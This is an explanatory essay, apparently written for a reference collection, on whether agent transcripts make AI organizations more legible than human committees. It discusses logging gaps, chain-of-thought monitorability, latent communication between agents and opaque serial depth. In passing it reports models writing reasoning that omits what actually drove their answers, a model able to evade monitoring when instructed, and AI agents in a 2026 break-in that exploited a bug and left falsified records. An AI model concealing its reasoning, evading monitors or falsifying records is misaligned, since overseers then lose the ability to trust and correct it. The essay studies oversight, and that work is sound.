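# Whether complete transcripts make AI organizations easier to understand than human committees

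## What each kind of organization records, and what it means to recover a reason

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can pursue a task, use other programs and send messages. An *AI organization* is a group of such agents that divides up work, exchanges messages and makes decisions, with few or no humans in it. Every message passes through a computer, so whoever runs the group can in principle store all of them. A human committee leaves minutes, the papers its members read, some e-mail and whatever the members remember. People disagree about whether the more complete record makes an AI organization easier to understand than a committee, though it seems that it should.

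Calling a group of AI agents an organization needs some defence. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts an existing catalogue of failures from 1,642 recorded runs of agent systems, almost perfectly, into the problems that organization theorists think any goal-directed group has to solve. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, draw similar parallels but maintain that agent systems and human organizations are fundamentally different. Managers set a firm's goals and contracts shape its incentives, whereas an agent system gets its goals from a user or provider and its incentives from a reward function, the scoring rule its designers chose. They also note that users of an agent system see only partly or indirectly what individual agents do.

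### How a team of agents works

The AI company Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model receives instructions in ordinary language and replies with text, some of which may be a *tool call*, a request to run a search, a command or other software. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

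Many models also write text for their own use before they act or answer, called the *chain of thought*. In an example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude models, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes some thinking and calls a weather tool, the tool returns 20°C and sun, and the model writes a sentence for the user.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that lets sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, split work as a team. One session acts as lead and starts the others as teammates. Each session has its own context window, the text that a model can read at one time. A shared list marks every task as pending, in progress or completed, and a teammate that finishes one task can pick up the next free one on its own. Each agent also has a mailbox, a file on disk that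 other agents write to. No agent automatically sees everything, because the lead reads what teammates send it, while the files they opened and the ideas they dropped stay in their own context windows.

The stored record of one agent's run is its *transcript*. It contains the instructions, messages, tool calls and results, and the chain of thought if it is saved. It can be very detailed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format for logging calls to AI models, also has fields for the exact model that replied and the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote. Other fields record the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, a number that makes the same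 request more likely to return the same result.

All of this is text, or numbers about text, and doesn't include the computation that produced the text. A model's *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to any input. The model combines incoming text with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and the temporary numbers this produces are its *activations*. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Ordinary logs keep the tokens and discard the activations, and the weights stay with the developer unless it publishes them. The same process produces the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought may or may not show what influenced the answer, and with latent reasoning, which a model carries out in activations alone, there is no text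 to read.

### What a committee leaves

People write most of a committee's record for a purpose, and much of it after the meeting. The agenda and papers go out beforehand. A secretary then drafts minutes, which typically give the decision, the follow-up actions and perhaps a line or two of reasons, and the members approve the draft later. The record may include a vote count, with or without names. E-mails sent before and after the meeting can be franker than the minutes, but they are spread across several people's accounts. For the rest, an investigator has to rely on the members' memories, and members may answer questions honestly and still be wrong. A committee's record doesn't capture what went on in its members' heads, just as an AI organization's transcript doesn't capture whatever produced the words in it.

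### Four questions

An organization is *legible* when an outsider with limited time can recover what it did and the operative reasons for it. That breaks down into four questions, each harder than the one before:

1. What happened?
2. What reasons did the members state?
3. Which reasons were operative?
4. What would have changed the decision?

A *stated reason* is a consideration that a human or AI member gives for a decision. An *operative reason* is one that made a difference to the decision, whether or not anyone stated it. The two often coincide, but a record of what members said cannot establish that they do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, notes that a passage can support an agent's claim even if the agent never retrieved the passage, and that the sequence of steps in a log establishes only their order. The survey tests whether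 a step depended on a source by removing or altering the source and running the agent again, except where the software itself launched the step in response to an event and can log the link directly.

Asking what would have changed the decision is broader than asking which reasons led to it, because the answer can include factors nobody considered, such as a longer repayment period or a different order of speakers.

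How easy an organization is to understand also depends on who is reading its records, why, and how much time they have. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to fix and will read one letter. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to compare hundreds of refusals and can spend months on them. An internal auditor with a free afternoon can read twenty pages of minutes, but would need help searching four thousand pages of transcript.

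### An invented loan refusal

In an invented case, a bakery applies to two banks for a £400,000 loan to open a second shop, with repayments of £80,000 a year. A committee of five people decides at one bank, and a team of five AI agents decides at the other. Both refuse for the same reason. The bakery would have £88,000 a year available for repayments, which is 1.1 times the amount due, and the minimum under each bank's policy is 1.25 times, or £100,000.

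The committee leaves an agenda, an analyst's thirty-page paper, a dozen e-mails, and half a page of minutes that record the ground for refusal and the vote of four to one. In one e-mail, a member reminds the chair that the bank lost money on two cafés in the same street last year. When asked later, one member remembers that the cafés decided the matter, and another doesn't remember anybody mentioning them.

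The agent team has a lead and four specialists, who look at the accounts, the collateral, the local market and the bank's policy. Its transcript contains five sets of instructions, 140 messages, 60 tool calls with their results, a final memo and about 300 pages of chain of thought. The market agent discusses a news story about the two cafés in its chain of thought, but in its message to the lead it says only that local demand looks weak. The lead mentions weak demand once in its own chain of thought and then writes a page about the 1.25 rule.

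| Question | Committee of five people | Team of five agents |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Date, vote and outcome, with little on how the discussion went | Nearly every step, with times |
| What reasons did the members state? | One ground in the minutes, others in the paper and e-mails | Everything any agent wrote, including remarks that never reached the lead |
| Which reasons were operative? | A hint in an e-mail and two conflicting memories | A visible route from the café story to the lead, and no proof that it mattered |
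| What would have changed the decision? | The members' guesses | No answer in the text, but the material for a new run |

The transcript is a much better record than the committee's of what happened and what the members said. Its advantage is smaller for operative reasons. An investigator can follow the café story from the news article to the market agent to the lead, which nobody could do for the committee, but still cannot tell whether the lead would have approved the loan if the story had never appeared. To learn what would have changed the decision, the first bank can ask its five members how they would have voted on £100,000, but their answers will only be opinions about a hypothetical vote. The second bank can alter the accounts and run its agents again from the recorded point. This is a *replay*, and it requires that the bank kept the exact inputs and can still use the same model.

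Operative reasons are hard to identify even with a replay. Suppose the cafés and the 1.25 rule were each enough to cause the refusal. The application would still be refused if either one were removed, so a tester who removes considerations one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

When five members each supply a figure, a doubt or a vote, the decision depends on how these combine, and often no single contribution was enough to produce it. This is called the *problem of many hands*. Each member can then truthfully say that the result was not their doing, and an outsider who examines the members one by one won't find anyone who made the decision.

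### What ordinary agent logs lack

The agent column in the table assumes a bank that stored everything, which real operators often don't do. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that with most deployed agent systems, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible. Logs often omit or only weakly show errors, retries, fallbacks (what an agent does when its first method fails), human approvals and handoffs between agents. In the paper's running example, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an e-mail. The log shows both actions but not that a policy check blocked an earlier e-mail, that the agent changed the content and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with that log cannot tell whether the run went normally or the agent got around the check.

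Logs can also list an action without the detail that would make the entry useful. For example, an entry may show that an agent queried a database but give neither the query nor the data that came back. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant steps recorded that field, no one can tell from the log whether the system kept the rule, however many events the log contains. Delegation creates another gap. When one agent passes a task to a second, which picks an outside add-on that calls an outside service, the log may show only that the second agent made a call. Protection against later editing is even rarer, and only two of the approaches the paper compares have any.

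It is hard to say how common these gaps are in commercial systems, because the paper measured them only indirectly and examined no commercial deployments. Its scan of six open-source projects, run with tools the researchers had built themselves, produced 617 security findings, from which the paper infers that the harder requirements of auditing probably go unmet too. The paper also has evidence that better logging adds little delay. A program that checked each tool call before it ran, and signed a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Even this program recorded only the agent that made the call, not the full chain of delegation behind it.

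The research literature has a similar gap. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods generally keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently record exchanges between agents, their reasoning and their permissions. This is a serious gap for an AI organization because the agents make group decisions through those exchanges. Some tools infer missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues caution that the agent never produced the inferred reasoning. Their review covers research methods, so it does not establish what companies store.

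What a log contains also depends on its default settings. OpenTelemetry tells developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. If the second bank used these defaults, it might know which model its policy agent used, when the agent ran and how many tokens it wrote, but it would not have the text.

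The bank may have no access to the chain of thought. Anthropic never returns the raw text to customers. A different model writes a summary, which many recent Claude models omit unless the customer asks for it. The customer receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request, so the bank could be storing reasoning it cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with the raw reasoning hidden and summaries available on request. A bank that ran an openly published model on its own machines could keep the whole text.

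Records also expire. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic, and deletes the file listing a team's members when the session ends. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offers only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history. If the bakery complained six months later, the records might be gone.

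An accurate entry can still mislead. When a teammate in Claude Code sends the lead a plan for approval, the software approves it on arrival, and Anthropic states that the lead does not review it. Someone who later read the record would naturally assume that the lead had considered the plan. Records are also sometimes falsified, and investigators of a July 2026 break-in by AI agents had to work with both false and missing records.

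Finally, when someone pastes an agent's paragraph into a report or an e-mail, the paragraph loses its connection to the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Every agent's word choice has to be biased this way from the start, and the method identifies who wrote a passage without giving the reason for it.

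## The case that a full transcript makes an AI organization easier to understand

The blogger markatwood, in *FOIA With a Memory*, puts the view at its boldest. (FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request US government records.) A petty official's real skill, according to the post, is deniability, which depends on never writing things down. An AI system reasons in text and keeps logs, so an office that installs one gains a colleague who "cannot stop taking minutes". Asking for the reasoning behind a decision then becomes a database query. The post gives no evidence for this, but researchers have defended most of the steps behind it in more careful terms. Assembled, the argument has four premises:

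1. Agents coordinate only through messages and shared files.
2. The system stores all of this text, and an investigator can search it.
3. A model has to write down its intermediate steps when the reasoning is hard.
4. The text means what a human reader would take it to mean.

If all four hold, the reasons for the organization's decisions are somewhere in its record. A committee fails the first three because its members also coordinate through tone of voice and long acquaintance, most of what they say is never recorded, and any of them can think about a loan for a week without writing anything down.

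### Text as the only channel

Ordinary agent systems satisfy premise 1 by design. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a planner agent writes a strategy, a critic replies in writing, and a coder edits the plan. Their messages also serve as an audit log.

*Role Architectures*, an essay on using language models for high-stakes work, recommends splitting large tasks among models that propose, evaluate and criticize, partly because people want solutions they can follow. A new role may need only a new set of instructions, and extra cross-checks take computing time instead of salaried staff. Dividing the work this way could let researchers study what each part reads, writes and communicates. On this view, a group of agents is easier to understand than one agent doing the same job, because the agents have to write something down at every handoff. An agent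 can still pass on a conclusion without its reasons, as the market agent in the bakery case did when it left the two cafés out of its message.

Designers can also have agents communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* covers a growing line of work on latent communication, in which agents exchange activations directly. One motive is capacity, since a token chosen from a vocabulary of V options carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) tested a sender and a receiver that communicated this way. Their messages could be compressed to the length of 8 tokens with competitive performance, which cut communication delay by a factor of up to 24. Even a complete log of those messages could be unintelligible to a human reader. The experiment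 had only two agents, so it doesn't show that whole organizations will soon work like this, but it does show that premise 1 depends on a design choice.

### Goals and plans kept as sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the fullest case for readable agents in their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model plus one or more files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. These sentences affect what the agent does because the surrounding program has the model summarize what the agent observes, adds the summary to these files, and then prompts the model for a plan based on what they contain.

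The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory and adds observations to a "memory stream". A language model scores the memories for importance, selects relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day canvassing. An observer can read his memory stream to find out why he is knocking on doors.

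Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that nobody can read the neural network underneath a language agent, but reply that nobody can read a person's neurons either, and people still explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. Language agents allow the same kind of explanation, except that their beliefs and desires are written down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also make the stronger claim that if someone asked GPT-4, the leading model of the time, for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match the ways it would change the plan under different circumstances. In this report's terms, the stated reasons would be the operative ones. They offer no experiment to support this claim, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is true.

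One objection is that the transcript could be misleading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version in which a very advanced model has goals of its own and writes plans that secretly serve them. They answer that the model doesn't know its output drives an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to record any long-term plot in the agent's memory file, where people could see it.

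The other version comes from an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023). When a prompt hinted at a particular answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced arguments for that answer that didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. As a further safeguard, they suggest having a second model grade every plan, or acting only when, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

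Some of these replies are weaker now than when they were first made. A teammate in a system like Claude Code's agent teams receives tools, a task list and messages from other agents, which tell it a lot about its role. Biased prompts are also normal in an organization. A lead that tells a specialist "this application looks weak to me" gives it much the same kind of hint that Turpin and colleagues used. The informal check on GPT-4 covers one old model, and later faithfulness experiments are much better evidence.

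The argument about memory is stronger. An agent that has to carry a plan from one session to the next must store it somewhere, which in an ordinary system means a text file. A long-running hidden plan should therefore leave traces, though a reader might not recognize them.

A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since people plan using everything stored in their brains, including what they have never put into words. The same question applies to the model, which relies in every plan on a great deal that it learned in training and that appears in no file.

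### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Premise 3 has the best theoretical support. More than forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes set out the argument: Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, and goes like this:

1. The model's layers form a stack. While processing one token, a layer can use what the layers below it computed for that token and for earlier ones. Inside the model, then, information moves up the stack or forward along the text, and never back down.
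2. Only the token written at the top goes back in at the bottom, so it is the only route by which a result from a high layer can return to a low one for more work.
3. Any chain of dependent steps that is too long for one trip up the stack must pass through written tokens.

If a model could manage 50 dependent steps per forward pass, it would have to write down an intermediate result at least 19 times to complete a task that needed 1,000. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem.

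Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. *Opaque serial depth* is the depth of only the computation between two points that a person can read, such as one token and the next.

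A small worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes 2 sequential steps, a multiplication and a simple cut-off. The second takes 4, because it also has to add four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output takes 3, for a total of 9. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the same method gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length would add only 20 steps. In a recurrent network, which carries hidden numbers forward from token to token, the number of sequential steps grows in direct proportion to the length of the text.

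Each step is elementary arithmetic, so 11,662 of them may amount to little thinking. The bound also applies only to steps that depend on one another, and a transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel in a single trip. This matters for the kind of decision committees make. Weighing thirty facts about a borrower into one overall impression may take much computation but few steps in sequence, and checking whether 1.1 is less than 1.25 takes hardly any. The argument therefore doesn't show that the lead agent at the second bank has to write down why it refused the bakery. If it does, the reason is what Korbak and colleagues call a *propensity* to think out loud, as opposed to a *necessity*, and they don't regard the propensity as robust.

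They also note that the argument shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. Other relevant reasoning, including the incriminating part, may not appear. The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what does appear, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. They expect current models to write more or less as people do, because the models first learned from human text, but they warn that heavier training on results alone could make this less true.

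A model's architecture can also change. In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used *recurrent depth*, running activations through the model repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) explained that part of the reasoning would then not be in words, and that OpenAI said it had limited the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head".

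Both statements can be true, because a better model may do more with the same depth. So what counts as "hard" in premise 3 depends on the model. Problems that once required a model to write out its reasoning may stop requiring it, even if the architecture stays the same.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in openly published models and mostly follows the number of layers. They expect that to continue with ordinary transformers, but designs that pass activations from token to token could increase depth greatly. Their measure deliberately counts a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material, even if later training has made the text illegible in practice. A low score therefore supports premise 3 but does not settle premise 4.

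A model's calculated depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate steps are judged readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that writes by revising a passage over many rounds. Its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

Astra provides some direct evidence on premise 4. OpenAI found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but it could evade monitoring when testers told it to. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's chief scientist has called the company's ability to rely on reading chains of thought "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words. Written reasoning was still useful to investigators, who used it to reconstruct the July 2026 break-in by AI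 agents, according to the same article.

### Examining an algorithm and questioning a person

Even if the text is unreliable, an AI organization might still be easier to investigate than a committee. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove in court that an employer discriminated. Managers may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know. An explanation like "she didn't seem like a good worker" could mean almost anything. Even a cooperative manager can't reliably say what he would have done had the applicant been a man. Statistics often can't settle the question, since a firm may have hired ten people in five years on the basis of twenty plausible qualifications.

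Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with a hiring formula a computer has learned from past data. They separate the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the procedure that produces the screener. People choose what the trainer should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it learns from, and an investigator can inspect all three choices. Outsiders can repeat the training to see whether the firm rigged it. They can also change one fact about an applicant and rerun the screener to see whether the score changes.

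Kleinberg and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to understand the formula by reading it, so it doesn't need premise 3 or premise 4. They say that reading the code won't reveal what an algorithm will do, and that one has to run it. Their argument does require the screener, trainer and data to be fixed and stored, so they exclude systems that retrain constantly, such as web search. They want the law to require such storage, and they warn that without safeguards algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect.

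They overstate the contrast a little when they call experiments on people making decisions impossible. They cite one themselves, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, and the CVs with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls. But that experiment shows a pattern across many employers, not why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant, which is what a court usually wants to know.

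A scoring formula is a much simpler thing than five language-model agents writing to each other, and only part of the argument carries over.

| What the investigator needs | Scoring formula | Team of language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| A decider that stays the same | A file the bank can keep | Instructions and inputs the bank can keep, and a model its supplier may change or withdraw |
| A definite objective | One named outcome, such as repayment | Instructions in ordinary language, on top of training rewards the developer chose |
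| A known set of inputs | A closed list of variables | Whatever the agents find, which a good transcript lists |
| An answer to "what if this fact were different?" | The same answer every time | Answers that may vary, since the model picks its words partly at random |
| A check on the training | An outsider with the data can repeat it | Few outsiders have the data or the computing power |

The ability to rerun a decision is the part of the argument that applies best to AI organizations, though replaying agents has its own complications. Kleinberg and colleagues also rely heavily on inspecting the trainer, which carries over least well. Their later paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), stresses that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-makers usually provide, but language models don't require it. A bank can tell its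 agents to "lend prudently" and get a decision, which brings back the vagueness of the "good worker". The bank can still keep a record of the exact instruction and of its choices of specialists and tools, and a court could ask why it made them.

### Local knowledge that has to arrive as text

The last argument comes from economics. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words, so nobody can collect it in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens this claim because it can digitize old records, extract experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking data, and find patterns that no person could list. A firm can then store and copy knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have.

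An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s ran a program from headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The program turned a shop manager's judgment about afternoon sales into instructions that someone else could inspect.

A complete transcript also shows how agents learned about anything that happened after their model's training ended. A loan officer who has worked in a town for twenty years remembers its history. But if the second bank's agents know that two cafés on the street failed last year, and their model's training ended before that, the fact must have reached them through a document, a search or a message.

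But stored knowledge isn't always readable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say it ends up in "databases, embeddings, and model weights". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and a person can't read reasons from it or from model weights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are studying who should control decisions in a firm, and for that question knowledge only has to be transferable. They also expect that some knowledge can't be codified yet, such as how to read a face or judge a rare case with little data.

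### Which premises evidence can settle

An engineer can test premise 1 by checking whether a system lets agents exchange anything besides logged text. To test premise 2, an auditor can pick an old decision, ask the operator for every message that led to it, and time how long an investigator takes to find the relevant ones. Premise 3 is partly a mathematical result about transformers, and researchers can measure the rest by giving models problems to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers can test premise 4 by planting or removing an influence and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

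Deciding how much of the reasoning an outsider needs to recover takes some judgement, since a rejected applicant can manage with less than a court. The comparison with committees needs a separate test. Researchers could give the same case to a committee and to a team of agents, plant a known influence in both, and see which record helps investigators find it more often in the same number of hours.

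## The case that a full transcript leaves the reasons out of reach

Someone can accept that the second bank stored every word its agents wrote and still deny, on either of two grounds, that those words reveal why it refused the bakery. The first, the *location argument*, is that the reasons lie in the model's weights and the text shows only its output. The second, the *capacity argument*, is that the reasons may well be in the text, but the text is too long or too obscure for anyone to find them.

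The location argument (that the reasons are not in the transcript) could be true even if the capacity argument (that there is too much text for people to find them) were false, and vice versa. More readers would not weaken the location argument, and even if agents honestly wrote down every reason, the important one could still be hard to find in 300 pages. A better search tool would help only with capacity. An objector who treats the two as one argument can switch to one whenever the evidence goes against the other.

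### Reasons that stay in the weights

Suppose the lead agent's last message is the word "refuse". The model computed that word from the application, the specialists' messages and billions of fixed weights. The weights contain whatever the model learned in training about small bakeries, thin margins and streets where shops fail. No agent sent that information in a message, so it isn't in the transcript.

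Having the lead write a page of reasoning first leaves the problem unsolved, because the same weights produce that page and it needs explaining too. The page cites the 1.25 rule, but it doesn't show why the model treated 1.1 as a fatal shortfall rather than as grounds for an exception, or why it mentioned weak demand only once.

*Tacit knowledge* is what people know and act on but do not, or cannot, put into words. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule only if the same internal structure, with a describable meaning, is at work in all the cases the rule covers. Behaving as if it knew the rule isn't enough. A model would tacitly know that food shops fail on a certain kind of street only if one internal state influenced its answers about a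 bakery, a sandwich bar and a juice stall. Davies doubted that complex neural networks could meet this condition. Budding replies that Davies's objection doesn't hold for language models, and analyses a technical example in which some current models might meet the condition.

If that is right, a consideration can influence hundreds of loan decisions without appearing in the written reasoning for any of them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated loan applications. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion turned a refusal into an approval, while the written reasoning discussed only the applicant's finances.

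### What copies of one model share

The agents in an AI organization may all be copies of one model. They would then share everything in the weights, so one copy could send another a fragment and rely on the recipient to fill in the rest.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how far models agree without exchanging any messages. In a typical game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. People often manage it by choosing 1, 50 or 100, which stand out. The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players made the same choice:

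CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If there are four options and four of five agents choose the same one, the index is 4 × 3 / (5 × 4) = 0.6, compared with 0.25 for random choices.

More than 20 models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed with one another substantially more. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate rationales and then chose arbitrarily, for example by picking the first option in a shuffled list. The models didn't reach agreement through the reasoning in the text.

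People clearly did better than the models on a set of questions first used in Nottingham. The models tended to choose options in the middle. An outsider therefore can't safely use human common sense to fill in what agents leave unsaid. However, these were multiple-choice games, and they don't show that agents pass hidden meanings in their messages.

Messages from the July 2026 break-in come closer to supporting this case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes one that ends "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent wanted ideas for exploiting a bug whose output no other part of the program used. Other agents soon joined in, but the investigators found such entries hard to interpret without a lot of context. Much of that context was in the agents' own transcripts, however, so the obstacle was more jargon, which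 an investigator can learn, than tacit knowledge.

A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that harmless-looking data could spread unintended behaviour this way without a reader noticing.

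This only weakly supports the location argument. The student changed because someone trained it on the numbers, whereas agents that exchange messages normally keep the same weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

Committees also have unstated context. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models currently can't access this knowledge. Members of a bank's credit committee may have similar knowledge after ten years of talking over lunch. If so, agents lack some of what a committee leaves unsaid, although copies of a model share other things that committee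 members don't.

### The same objection applies to people

The location argument may prove too much. If words never express a reason when an unreadable process produced them, then no person has ever given a reason, since, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out, nobody can read a person's neurons either.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, say that critics of automated decisions hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. A person explaining a decision, even after months of thought, typically names the one factor that seemed decisive and briefly defends it. Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. They argue that since we accept explanations by beliefs and desires from judges and officials, we should look for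 something equivalent from algorithms and stop treating a view of their inner workings as the ideal.

This reply weakens the location argument as a comparison between AI organizations and human committees. If weights are as unreadable as neurons, neither group is easier to understand on that count, and the AI organization still has the better record of what happened and what each member said.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) offers a way to restore the difference, which is that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. If a loan officer says she refused a bakery because of its thin margin, and next week approves a business with a thinner one, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She knows this, so a reason she partly invented at the time can guide her later decisions. Peters cites experiments in which people were tricked into defending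 a choice they hadn't made, and many stuck with it when asked again. In one study of policy opinions, the change lasted a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

The AI systems Peters has in mind pair a decision-making program with a separate program that explains it but can't change it. A language-model agent's written reasons, by contrast, become part of its own input and can influence the rest of the run, along with any other agents it sends them to. This effect ends with the run unless the software saves the reasons where later agents will read them. The second bank could do this by keeping a file of past grounds for refusal, much as a committee keeps precedents.

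Peters's point gives an outsider some reason to trust that the committee's stated grounds will predict its next refusal, but less reason to trust that they explain its last one. He knew of no experiment that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

The location argument supports the claim that AI organizations are no easier to understand than committees only if measurements show that agents' stated reasons differ from their actual reasons more often than committee members' do. The difference also has to be large enough to outweigh the transcript's other advantages. Defenders of the argument must also show that investigators can't find the actual reasons without reading the weights, for example by replaying a decision with one fact changed.

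### A record nobody has time to read

At two minutes a page, the 300 pages of chain of thought about the bakery would take ten hours to read. A regulator comparing 400 such refusals would need 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The same regulator could read half-page committee minutes for 400 refusals in a day.

Ananny and Crawford made the best-known general case against equating access with understanding, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). People who call for transparency, they say, assume that observing a system gives insight, that insight gives the knowledge needed to govern it, and that more visible facts therefore mean more control. They list ten ways in which this goes wrong. Some are about politics, such as disclosure that changes nothing because the exposed party can't be shamed. Four bear directly on transcripts:

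- **Volume can hide things.** This may happen by accident, or because an organization that has to disclose its records deliberately hands over so many that nobody can find the important ones.
- **Seeing a system isn't the same as understanding it.** People learn how a complex system works by changing parts of it and watching what happens.
- **Full access may not be enough.** Engineers whose image-recognition systems mislabelled people couldn't say exactly where the fault lay, though they had complete access to the design.
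- **Systems change.** Even complete disclosure of the code and data describes them at one moment.

Ananny and Crawford conclude that we should examine how a system's people, code and institutions connect, and not only what happens inside one component. For the second bank, that would mean looking beyond the five agents to the manager who wrote their instructions, the company that trained the model and whoever acts on the final memo.

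Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much readers understand. It is also about systems of code and data, which are much harder to read than messages in English. The image-recognition example belongs to the location argument, because the engineers had access but lacked a readable mechanism, so more reading time wouldn't have helped them. The point about changing parts of a system counts in favour of AI organizations if their operators can replay decisions.

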